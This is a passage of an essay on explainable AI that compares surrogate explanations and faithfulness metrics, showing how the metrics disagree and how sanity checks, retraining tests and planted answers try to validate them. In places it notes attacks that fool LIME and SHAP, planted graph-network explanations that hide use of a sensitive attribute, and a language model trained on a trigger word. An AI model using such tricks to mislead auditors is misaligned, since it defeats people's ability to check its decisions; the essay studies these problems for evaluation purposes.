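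Counterfactual explanations come from running the black box itself, so they cannot be false about its output. Sullivan argues that they can still fail, because someone has to choose one counterfactual out of many, and the right choice depends on the purpose. Suppose an applicant's sex made the biggest difference to a bank's decision to refuse her a loan. An explanation meant to help her get a loan would leave this out, since she can't change it, and might tell her to pay off some debt. That may be good advice, but it hides the discrimination if she takes it as the reason for the refusal. Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien therefore suggest calling such statements recommendations.

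The two purposes also allow different simplifications. An explanation of f can ignore how the features affect one another in the real world, but advice on what to do cannot. Sullivan cites a survey that found that most methods for giving such advice are not even designed to include a causal model of these effects.

One remedy is to use several explanations instead of expecting one to do everything. Chemists use two models of chemical bonds that make incompatible assumptions, because each captures something the other misses. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals could complement each other in the same way, and an attack that works on one might fail on the others. Slack and colleagues' attacks on LIME did not work on SHAP, although their attacks on SHAP did affect LIME. But nobody has a good rule for combining explanations that conflict, and seeing several at once can confuse people. Sullivan thinks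 this remedy may suit engineers who audit models more than it suits the general public.

### Do users know where a surrogate fails?

The comparison with physics is weakest at the last stage of Sullivan's framework. People who use the ideal gas law generally know where its idealizations lie. Physicists can also derive a more exact equation from statistical mechanics and show that the extra terms become negligible at low pressure. Jack has no such theory of f. What Dr Jill learns about the limits of Jack's surrogate may also be no use for her next patient, who gets a different surrogate.

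Both defenders and users of surrogates recognise the problem. Páez requires full disclosure of a surrogate's limitations, and quotes Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues' warning that a local approximation can mislead people who do not know where it fails. Engineers, who often replace slow simulations with faster surrogates, face the same problem. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that explanations of a surrogate are meaningful only where it is accurate and its data faithfully represent the original simulation.

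A local surrogate can be less accurate close to the case it explains than over the whole neighbourhood. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, tested surrogates for a neural network that sorts points in a plane into two classes. Burger chose 50 points where the network was almost undecided, fitted a surrogate around each, and measured the average squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities. This difference was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the point being explained. The second figure corresponds to a typical disagreement of about 33 percentage points.

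Burger also compared each surrogate g with a constant guess r, using the score

$$1-\frac{D(g,f)}{D(r,f)}$$

where D is the average squared difference from the network f. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the surrogate is no better than the guess. The surrogates averaged 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 near the point. The overall figures hide this because, with the random changes Burger used, only about 4 per cent of the altered points fall in the inner region.

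This is a hard test, since a network's output tends to change quickly near its decision boundary. Burger also fitted these surrogates without the extra weight that LIME gives to the closest points, so LIME itself might do better. But people often want explanations of borderline decisions, and the experiment shows that a surrogate with a good average score may still fit a particular case poorly.

In a second experiment, Burger added random noise to real census records, and about 73 per cent of the altered records broke physical limits, for example by having a negative age or negative capital gains. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. In a third experiment, changing how the program drew the altered records changed the surrogates' coefficients without a comparable change in how well the surrogates matched the model. Users could therefore get different accounts of which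 features mattered, and comparing the surrogates' fidelity would help them little in choosing between those accounts.

Oh defends post-hoc explanations with a principle called *bounded factivity*, which requires an explanation to be true only within limits that its users know about, but admits that nobody has yet made this measurable. Oh also replies to Rudin that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world, so anyone who accepts it should accept a simplified explanation of a black box. This comparison overlooks the fact that an interpretable model makes the diagnosis itself. Even if it is wrong about Jack's disease, Dr Jill can read it to see exactly how it reached its diagnosis. A surrogate can be wrong both about the disease and about how the black box reached its diagnosis.

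Oh makes a better point about access. Researchers can query an AI system systematically, so they can look for the limits of a surrogate more thoroughly than is usually possible with nature. For Jack, they could compare g with f on thousands of realistic records close to his, report the error, and search for the nearest patients on whom the two models disagree. They would then give Dr Jill the surrogate with a warning not to use it for patients with a fever. But if three simple rules diagnosed the disease as well as f does, she would have no reason to accept even a well-tested false explanation, and Rudin would be right that the hospital should use the rules.

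## How is faithfulness measured, and why do the measures disagree?

If the hospital keeps using f, somebody has to find out whether the explanations of f's diagnoses are faithful. Nobody has a list of correct explanations to compare them with, so researchers work out what an explanation implies about the model's behaviour, change the input, and check whether the output changes as implied. Dr Jill does this when she changes the heart rate in Jack's record and runs f again.

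This test has many versions. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed metrics for faithfulness and other qualities and sorted them into 41 groups. The measures in this section use only the model's outputs, so they can test whether an explanation agrees with the model on altered inputs, but not whether it matches the model's computation. Even measures of this one kind often rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

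### Three formulas

Let s(x) be the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability that f assigns to Jack's disease. After changing the input, researchers track the score for that same output, even if another output now scores higher.

*Infidelity*, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a measure for feature attributions. It applies random changes I to the input and compares each change in the score with the change that the attributions φ predict:

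$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=E_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The term φᵀI is the sum of each feature's change multiplied by that feature's attribution. Lower infidelity is better, and 0 means the attributions predicted every change in the model's output exactly.

Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for rationales in 2020:

$$\text{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}) \qquad\qquad \text{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

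*Comprehensiveness* is how far the score falls when one removes only the rationale R. If the output depended on R, the fall should be large, so higher is better. *Sufficiency* is how far the score falls when one keeps only R. If R was enough to support the output, the fall should be small, so lower is better, despite the name. Researchers can also apply both measures to a feature attribution by treating its few highest-ranked features as the rationale.

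Researchers can delete words from a text, but they "remove" a feature from a patient record by setting it to a baseline, such as zero or the population average.

### Opposite rankings from one function

Suppose a model has three yes-or-no features, and its score is

$$s=0.7\max(x_1,x_2)+0.2\,x_3$$

Either x₁ or x₂ is enough to contribute the full 0.7. The input is (1, 1, 1), so the score is 0.9. Removing a feature means setting its value to 0.

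| Rationale | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only it | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁} | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| {x₃} | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

{x₃} is the better rationale by comprehensiveness, but {x₁} is better by sufficiency. Removing x₁ has no effect while x₂ is still there, but x₁ alone is enough to produce most of the score. The rationale {x₁} is therefore false if it means "the score would have been lower without x₁" and true if it means "x₁ was nearly enough by itself". Readers can't tell which is meant from a list of features alone.

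Adding the two measures together shows where the conflict comes from:

$$\text{COMP}(R)+\text{SUFF}(R)=\bigl[s(x)-s(0)\bigr]+\bigl[s(x)+s(0)-s(x^{R})-s(x^{\setminus R})\bigr]$$

Here s(0) is the score with every feature removed. The first bracket is the same for every rationale. The second bracket is the interaction between R and the other features, which is zero when their effects are additive. If it were zero for every rationale, the sum would be constant, so a rationale with higher comprehensiveness would always have a lower sufficiency score and the two rankings would agree. In the example, the interaction is 0 for {x₃} but −0.7 for {x₁}, because x₁ and x₂ duplicate each other.

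Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove more generally that when features are divided into groups, such as patches of a photograph, interactions between the groups cause disagreements among explanation methods and among faithfulness metrics. Without those interactions, a single explanation is best on every metric. They therefore recommend choosing groups that interact less with each other. If we treat x₁ and x₂ as one feature, removing the pair lowers the score by 0.7 and keeping only the pair lowers it by 0.2, so the pair beats x₃ on both measures. However, the explanation no longer distinguishes x₁ from x₂. In a network where nearly everything interacts, the groups might have to be so large that they explain little.

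*DeepFaith* (2025) seems to resolve the disagreement between metrics without grouping. It restates six metrics in a common framework and proves that one way of assigning importance is optimal on all of them. This result has to depend on which metrics it includes and how it restates them, because in the example no single feature is the best rationale on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

More than two measures can conflict. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega construct a score with four yes-or-no features and compare three attributions of the same output. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution first. The attribution with a perfect infidelity of 0 ranks last on the other two measures. It correctly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but sufficiency and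 comprehensiveness depend on the effect of removing or keeping two features together.

### Curves and correlations

To compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency, researchers must decide how many features belong in the rationale. A *deletion curve* avoids this decision. Researchers remove the features one at a time, starting with those the attribution ranks highest, and plot the model's score after each step. A good ranking should make the score fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. For an *insertion curve*, they start from a blurred image and restore the pixels in the same order. The score should rise quickly, so a large area is better.

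To calculate *faithfulness correlation*, researchers choose many random subsets of the features, all of the same size. They replace each subset with baseline values and record how far the score falls. They then correlate these falls with the summed attributions of the replaced features. A correlation of 1 means that the falls increase exactly linearly with the sums. Halving every attribution would leave the correlation unchanged, although it would usually change the infidelity.

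The size of the subsets can reverse the result. We can compare two attributions for the example above. Attribution A is (0, 0, 0.2), which is how far the score falls when we remove each feature alone. Attribution B is (0.35, 0.35, 0.2), the features' Shapley values when absent features are set to 0.

| Measure | Attribution A | Attribution B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation, removing one feature at a time | 1 | −1 |
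| Faithfulness correlation, removing two at a time | −1 | 1 |
| Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | 0 | 0.08 |
| Infidelity, removing every possible combination | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Removing a single feature makes a difference only when that feature is x₃, which has the lowest value in B. When features are removed in pairs, the largest fall comes from removing x₁ and x₂, which have a value of 0 in A. A researcher who reported only a faithfulness correlation of 1 could be describing either attribution.

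### Disagreement in experiments

Real networks have far more features and interactions than this. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) studied a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They made saliency maps with four methods, including a version of SHAP. As a baseline, they added an edge detector, a filter that finds outlines in a photograph without using the network. They then scored the maps for 10,000 photographs by replacing pixels and measuring how the network's confidence changed.

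For one measure, the researchers replaced the pixels that a map marked as most relevant, so a larger fall in confidence was better. When they used the average colour as the replacement, a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient came first. For another measure, they replaced the least relevant pixels, so a smaller fall was better. The order reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best, SHAP third and the gradient method last.

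An edge detector produces its map without using the network, so the map cannot be faithful to the network. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the edge detector scored well on this measure because it gives low relevance to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas removes little that the network could use. A map can therefore score well by identifying parts of the photograph that would be uninformative to almost any network.

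They also tried a measure that replaces one pixel at a time and correlates the change in the model's confidence with the pixel's relevance. Across the photographs, the correlation between its scores and those of the most-relevant-first measure was only 0.34 for one saliency method and 0.00 for SHAP. The replacement colour also affected the scores. When the researchers replaced the most relevant pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, the new scores had correlations of 0.58 to 0.77 with the original ones across the four methods.

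Each measure also ranked the methods differently from one photograph to the next. Tomsett and colleagues summarised this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is always the same and 0 if it varies as much as chance would produce. It never exceeded 0.48, and values below 0.65 are often regarded as unreliable. This variation does not necessarily count against the measures, since one method could really be more faithful for frogs and another for trucks. The low correlations between measures are stronger evidence against them, because they concern the same maps of the same photographs. The researchers tested only one network, so they present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

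Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, also found that the measures disagree about explanations of models for tabular data, which leaves users unsure which explanation to choose. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two measures for language models' explanations of their own answers disagreed on about 48 per cent of the questions in one dataset. Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to use several different measures and report where they disagree.

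Some of the measures partly agree, however. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared four explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on 13 real tabular datasets and four kinds of model. They used each method's output to estimate how much each value of a feature adds to the model's output, then summed these estimates over the features to predict the model's outputs on new cases. They measured fidelity by how well these predictions matched the model's actual outputs. For a given model and dataset, the ranking of the four methods by this measure had an average rank correlation of 0.45 with their ranking by faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with their ranking by infidelity. Identical rankings would give 1, and unrelated ones would average about 0.

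Scale probably explains some of the remaining difference. LIME's attributions were systematically too small. Unadjusted, they reproduced 54 per cent of the variation in the models' outputs, but fitting a new weight for each feature raised this to 76 per cent. The same correction raised SHAP's figure only from 80 to 82 per cent. LIME's attributions contained much of the right information but had the wrong magnitudes, so LIME's rank depends on whether a measure takes magnitude into account.

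### Explanations that are too large

A faithfulness score can also depend on which changes to the input the measure allows, as research on graph neural networks shows. These networks take as input a graph of points joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and an explanation picks out the part of the graph that mattered. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) fit seven measures for such explanations into one template. The measures differ in how they quantify a change in the output and in which changes to the graph they allow. They prove that, for some networks and graphs, choosing a different set of allowed changes while keeping everything else fixed can move an explanation's score across its entire range.

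In one experiment, they scored the explanations of three networks from 0 to 100. LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78 when the allowed changes included replacing everything outside the explanation with material from another graph. When the researchers only deleted a fixed number of links, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. These gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs, so the reversal is weak evidence by itself, and the proof is more convincing.

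They also found that adding irrelevant links to an explanation does not lower its score on several measures of *necessity*, the counterpart of comprehensiveness for graphs. Comprehensiveness has the same fault. In the three-feature example, the rationale {x₁, x₂, x₃} scores 0.9 on comprehensiveness, the highest possible value, and a perfect 0 on sufficiency. An explanation that includes the whole input therefore gets the best score on both measures, unless researchers limit its size. DeYoung and colleagues dealt with this by averaging scores over rationales of several fixed lengths, from 1 to 50 per cent of the words in a text.

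Azzolin and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of links from the explanation. If most of its links are irrelevant, the deletions often miss the ones that matter and leave the output unchanged, which lowers the score. They tested this by enlarging GSAT's explanations from the top 30 per cent of links to the top 90 per cent. An existing measure rose from 18 to 21, while theirs fell from 54 to 34.

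Even with a correction of this kind, perfect faithfulness is not a sensible goal for every network. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation *strictly faithful* if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. Some graph networks are *injective*, meaning roughly that they never treat two different graphs as the same. For an injective network that classifies whole graphs, the only strictly faithful explanation is the entire graph, whatever the network has learned. Any shorter explanation of such a network is therefore less than strictly faithful, as in Rudin's argument about complete faithfulness.

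Most faithfulness measures can also miss a much worse failure, in which a network's explanations have nothing to do with how it reaches its outputs. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) reports that some graph networks that produce their own explanations can fail this way while predicting as well as possible. Such explanations sometimes arise in ordinary training, but an attacker could also plant them to hide a network's use of a sensitive attribute.

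### Three choices behind every measure

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega try to explain why so many measures exist. They write each one as a *faithfulness functional* with three components:

$$\text{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\,\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega;s)\bigr]$$

Here e is the explanation of the model's output for x. The components are:

- **Comparisons (ν):** which altered inputs x′ to try, and how often. Each comparison ω supplies one altered input.
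- **Assessment (ℓ):** what counts in the explanation's favour, given the scores s(x) and s(x′).
- **Aggregation (𝒜):** how to combine the assessments into one number.

For infidelity, the comparisons are random perturbations, the assessment is the negative squared prediction error, and the aggregation is the mean. The error is negated so that higher values are better, as the functional requires.

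Shanklin and colleagues rebuild eight measures in this form. They count a reconstruction as successful only if it ranks every pair of explanations exactly as the original measure does. They set conditions to keep the components separate. For example, the rule for choosing comparisons may use the explanation but may not run the model again to find convenient inputs.

| Group | Measure | Change to the input | Result that favours the explanation |
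|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Random perturbations | The attributions predict the change in the score |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Replace random subsets of a fixed size | The score falls further when the replaced attributions add up to more |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Remove the rationale | The score falls |
| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve | Replace more and more of the highest-ranked features | The score falls quickly |
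| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | Add noise to the highest-ranked features | The score changes in either direction |
| Retained support | Sufficiency | Keep only the rationale | The score stays high |
| Retained support | Insertion curve | Restore more and more of the highest-ranked features | The score rises quickly |
| Retained support | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Add noise to all the other features | The score hardly changes |

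Each group of measures tests a different claim that an explanation might imply. Correspondence measures test how well attributions predict changes in the score. Dependence measures test whether changing the features identified by the explanation changes the output. Measures of retained support test whether those features are enough to maintain the output.

Measures within a group can still conflict. Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve both give an explanation a better rating when the score falls, but they use different inputs. Seven of the eight measures average their assessments, and the eighth, faithfulness correlation, computes a correlation. None uses the worst case, although a doctor might reasonably care more about an explanation's largest error than its average one. The functional could cover the worst case by aggregating with the minimum.

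The framework does not cover the well-known "remove and retrain" test, which deletes the supposedly important pixels from the training images, trains a new network on the altered images, and checks whether its accuracy falls. The test does not fit the functional because it changes the model as well as the input.

### Is faithfulness one requirement?

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that people have not fully specified. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is accurate, but it is often unclear what a rationale or an attribution claims. A rationale can mean that the output depended on the features it identifies or that those features were enough to produce it. An attribution can be a forecast of score changes, a ranking of features, or a way of selecting the top few. Once someone specifies the claim, the inputs it covers, and how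 strictly it must hold, the claim is either accurate or not.

The three-feature example fits this account well. The function is fully known, yet the choice between {x₁} and {x₃} depends on what the rationale means. The dispute over Shapley values had a similar cause.

Another explanation is that researchers have different concepts of faithfulness, as people have different concepts of fairness. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight measures share one standard, because each judges an explanation by the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. But they guaranteed this by including only measures that use those scores. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's computation would reject all eight, however they were specified. The heart-first and potassium-first procedures, which differ only in their steps, show that these concepts really differ. Shanklin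 and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models, and even there it seems right only for people who already agree that behaviour is what matters.

Alternatively, the measures might be imperfect gauges of a single quantity. Shanklin and colleagues object that their reconstructions reproduce each measure's rankings exactly, so the measures must define different quantities. But different quantities can be rough indicators of the same thing, even when each is measured precisely, as a child's height and shoe size are of age. A better objection is that a gauge needs a fixed target, and a bare list of features does not supply one. In the example, nobody could say whether comprehensiveness or sufficiency is closer to the truth without first deciding what the rationale claims.

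But some of the disagreement in experiments does look like measurement error. Tomsett and colleagues' rankings changed depending on whether the test filled gaps with random colours or the average colour, a choice that few people asking whether a saliency map is faithful care about. Either filling can also produce unnatural images. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations by shuffling their values, the infidelity measure failed to detect it. It is hard to think of a reasonable claim on which a shuffled explanation would be as good as the original. Shanklin and colleagues allow that some choices, such as the baseline, could be part of the claim in one setting and a source of error in another.

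The choice of measure should therefore start from what people will use the explanation for. If Dr Jill suspects that a nurse misread Jack's pulse, she needs to know whether the diagnosis depends on his heart rate, so she should use a dependence measure. If she doubts his laboratory results but trusts his heart rate, she needs to know whether his heart rate alone would support the diagnosis, so she should use a measure of retained support. Shanklin and colleagues apply the same approach to the notices American lenders send to people they refuse credit, and find that the purpose of a notice settles some of the choices but leaves others open.

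Those open choices let the tester pick a flattering measure. The company that licenses f could try several baselines and subset sizes and publish only the best score. Azzolin and colleagues argue that anyone who certifies an explanation as faithful should have to disclose these settings. Choosing the settings before seeing any scores would be safer still, because a company could disclose its settings and still have picked them for the result.

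## How can a measure of faithfulness be checked?

Even if the company fixed its settings in advance, Dr Jill would still need a reason to believe that its score measures faithfulness. People usually check an instrument against something they already know, as a shop checks its scales with a one-kilogram weight. A complex model has no known correct explanation to check against. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who knew what mattered to the model would have no need to estimate it. People can't find the correct explanation by looking at the input either. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of a bird, where an outline of the bird can't be assumed to be the correct explanation because the network may have recognised the bird partly by the background.

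A bad score therefore has several possible causes. Suppose an explanation of Jack's diagnosis names a hospital ward and scores badly on comprehensiveness. The explanation method may have misreported f. Or f may rely on the ward, but the measure failed to detect this because the rest of the record reveals the ward. Or f may behave so erratically on altered records that no short explanation would score well. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) calls the difficulty of telling whether the method or the model is at fault the *blame problem*. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by setting up situations in which they know at least part of the right answer.

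### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model should change when the model changes drastically. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back until none of the learned weights remained, and compared the network's saliency maps along the way. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels. Such a network can't have learned what distinguishes one class from another, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

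Plain gradient maps changed in both tests, as they should, and so did the maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map when every weight was random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

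Integrated gradients adds up gradients on a path from a blank image to the real one. Its result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. A bird was still visible in the map after they had scrambled much of the network, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their values, ignoring sign, stayed similar. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the scrambling began.

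*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that these verdicts depend on the images used. Its tests used pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed. When a picture contains only one object, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned.

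*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that scrambling a network's weights changes the maps produced by methods that leave the gradients unmodified, but noted that the result depends on how the random weights are drawn. It also suggested that scrambling may make the network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. The noise alone could then change a map, even one that did not reflect what the network had learned.

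Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. A program that coloured pixels at random, using the network's weights as the seed, would pass both tests even though its maps would not be faithful.

### Strange inputs and retraining

Measures that delete features, such as comprehensiveness, have a different problem, which also arose with the records of pregnant men. A network that was never trained on photographs with missing pixels may fail because the photograph is unlike its training data, rather than because the missing pixels mattered.

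Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be, using ResNet-50, a common image network, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network classified 76.68 per cent of intact photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But new networks trained on photographs altered in this way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information was still there, so most of the original network's loss of accuracy must have come from the images being unlike those it was trained on.

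The remove-and-retrain test, or ROAR, trains and tests new networks on images that lack the pixels an explanation method ranks highest. The more the new networks' accuracy falls, the better the method is judged to be. Gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of an explanation map, did far better.

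Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks they test are not the ones the explanations describe. This matters most when features are redundant. Suppose f uses only heart rate, and low potassium always accompanies a fast heart rate. A correct explanation ranks heart rate first. But a model retrained without heart rate can use potassium and be just as accurate, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues reply that accuracy will drop sharply once all the redundant features are removed. The drop would show which features carry the same information, but not which of them f used.

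Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data has a similar difficulty. They generated 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features at the top. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as those 12 were removed. With retraining, it did not fall until the informative ones began to go, which Hooker and colleagues count as a success for ROAR. But all 16 features share the same noise, and a least-squares model will generally use the 12 uninformative ones, as suppressor variables, to cancel that noise in the other four. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original model relied on those 12 features, while ROAR correctly showed that a retrained model could predict the label just as well without them.

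A map can even get a good ROAR score without containing any information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with a two-pixel image whose first pixel equals the label and whose second is noise. A rule that always marks the first pixel gets the best possible score, because removing that pixel removes all the information about the label. The rule gets the same score when the model it is supposed to explain uses only the second pixel.

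Real images show the same weakness. Song and colleagues blanked out half of each image in a set of bird photographs, without using a model to choose the pixels. Retrained networks were 71 per cent accurate when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28 per cent accurate when they formed a single rectangle. ROAR seems to favour maps that mark solid areas. Blurring a map makes its marked areas more solid, and it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring doesn't use the model and so cannot add information about it. The blur result is slightly weaker evidence because blurring can make a map more accurate by removing noise. That cannot explain the result for the random rectangles, which were never based on a model.

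Researchers who want to test the original model have to keep using altered inputs, but they can look for signs that the alterations have distorted the result. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods by deletion and insertion curves depends heavily on what fills the missing parts of the input, as Tomsett and colleagues had found for other measures. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) checks whether the insertion score, as it rises, still depends on the internal features that supported the original prediction. If it doesn't, the network has reached the same output by another route, and the high score is little evidence about the original route. This check requires access to the network's internals, which the company that licenses f might refuse.

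### Planting the answer

Another approach is to create data in which only certain features are useful. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* does this by placing circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scene does not predict the shape, so the paper counts any highlighting of the scene as an error. This assumes that the trained network uses the whole shape and nothing else. A network might recognise a square by one corner, and a map that correctly highlighted that corner would miss most of the square. *xaitimesynth* (2026), which generates similar tests for data that vary over time, cites the criticism that planted features may not match what the model has learned. Wilming and colleagues' linear data have this limitation by design, because they define the correct answer as the features related to the label, not the features the model uses.

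*Hide and Seek* (2026) tests explanations more directly against the model by planting a shortcut in the training data. It adds a coloured block, with one colour for each class, to between 0 and 100 per cent of the training images, and trains a separate classifier at each percentage. Classifiers trained on more images with blocks do worse when the blocks are missing, which is independent evidence that they rely on them. As the percentage rises, a faithful method should therefore give less weight to the real contents of the images. The test can show that a method follows this trend, but it doesn't supply the right explanation of any single output.

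Lee and colleagues build small networks by hand so that they know, without guessing, which rule each one follows. In their *cancellation* test, one feature can cancel the effect of another. For example, a normal temperature should not reassure a doctor if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. In their *interaction* test, the weight of one feature depends on another, as salary might count differently for older and younger borrowers. They also train ordinary networks on the same data. The table gives the average squared difference between each method's attributions and the planted ones, so lower is better.

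| Method | Cancellation, built by hand | Cancellation, trained | Interaction, built by hand | Interaction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

On the handmade networks, Shapley value sampling appears much better than integrated gradients at cancellation and much worse at interaction. On the trained networks, the two methods perform about equally in both tests, given how much the results vary between runs. Lee and colleagues suspect that their handmade cancellation network pushes gradients to zero, which makes gradient-based methods fail, and that a trained network spreads the same behaviour over many neurons. Their table supports their warning that results on handmade networks may not carry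 over to real ones.

The trained networks learned the cancellation rule only approximately, so some of the error in that column may come from the networks rather than the explanations. A similar problem arose with images of shapes on textured backgrounds, where about 95 per cent of the attribution fell on the shape for one kind of network, but only about 70 per cent for a vision transformer. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer attends more freely to the rest of the image. If so, the transformer's attributions could be perfectly faithful despite the lower figure.

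The planted attributions also depend on how they are calculated. Lee and colleagues set inputs to a baseline, usually zero, which favours methods that work similarly. In another test, they trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. A method that deletes one word at a time put all of its attribution on the trigger. Shapley value sampling put 67 per cent there, LIME 37 per cent, KernelSHAP 14 per cent and integrated gradients 4 per cent. In a second version of the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably, no method put more than 8 per cent on it.

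Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's results to its linear surrogate. But with enough samples, KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling should converge on the same Shapley values, so much of the gap between them probably comes from using too few samples.

Planted answers are most convincing as a way to catch mistakes. The DeepLIFT method had an average error of 62.9 on a test where it should have been nearly perfect. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a popular software library whose version of DeepLIFT applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. When they corrected it, the error fell to zero.

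### Can the measures recognise a bad explanation?

Researchers can use the same idea to test a measure directly, by counting how often it gives a better score to an explanation known to be faithful than to one known to be unfaithful. Chan and colleagues called this frequency *diagnosticity* and used random explanations as the unfaithful ones.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) makes the comparison harder by editing facts stored in language models. One edit might make a model treat Lyon as a Spanish city, and another might make a copy of the model treat Madrid as a French one. Both versions would say that Lyon and Madrid are in the same country. "Both cities are in Spain" would be a faithful explanation for the first version but not for the second, though it sounds equally convincing for both. Across three tasks, every measure tested often did little or no better than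 chance.

This result is damaging, but it depends on the edits. An edit might change what a model says about Lyon without changing every route by which it answers questions about Lyon, and the "faithful" explanation would then be partly unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that such frameworks supply a correct answer only under their own procedures. It instead trains a model to do better on one measure and checks whether the model's scores on others also improve. It concludes that researchers should spend less effort looking for a universal score and more on establishing what each measure can detect and where it fails.

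### What an attribution cannot reveal

Some questions about a model are beyond certain explanations however well one measures them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its attributions φ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline inputs:

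$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-E[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

Suppose Dr Jill wants to know whether a slightly lower heart rate would lower Jack's score. Two possible models use only the heart rate, and the baseline is a record with a heart rate of 66. The scores change linearly between the values in the table.

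| Heart rate | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 86 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 96 (Jack) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 106 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

A complete and linear method must give heart rate an attribution of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for both models. But a slightly lower heart rate would lower Jack's score under model A and raise it under model B. Dr Jill cannot tell from the 0.8 which would happen.

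The theorem generalises this. Choose any two ways in which a model might respond to a feature near x. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct verdict over all the models that respond in one way, and sensitivity the lowest probability over all those that respond in the other. If the verdict depends only on the attributions, then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss has a 0.5 probability of being right for each response, and no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee better. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by showing that there are always two models, one with each response, that have identical attributions. Any rule must treat the two models alike, so raising its chance of being right about one lowers its chance of being right about the other.

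The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature varies continuously around x, and the baseline includes values outside the region in question.
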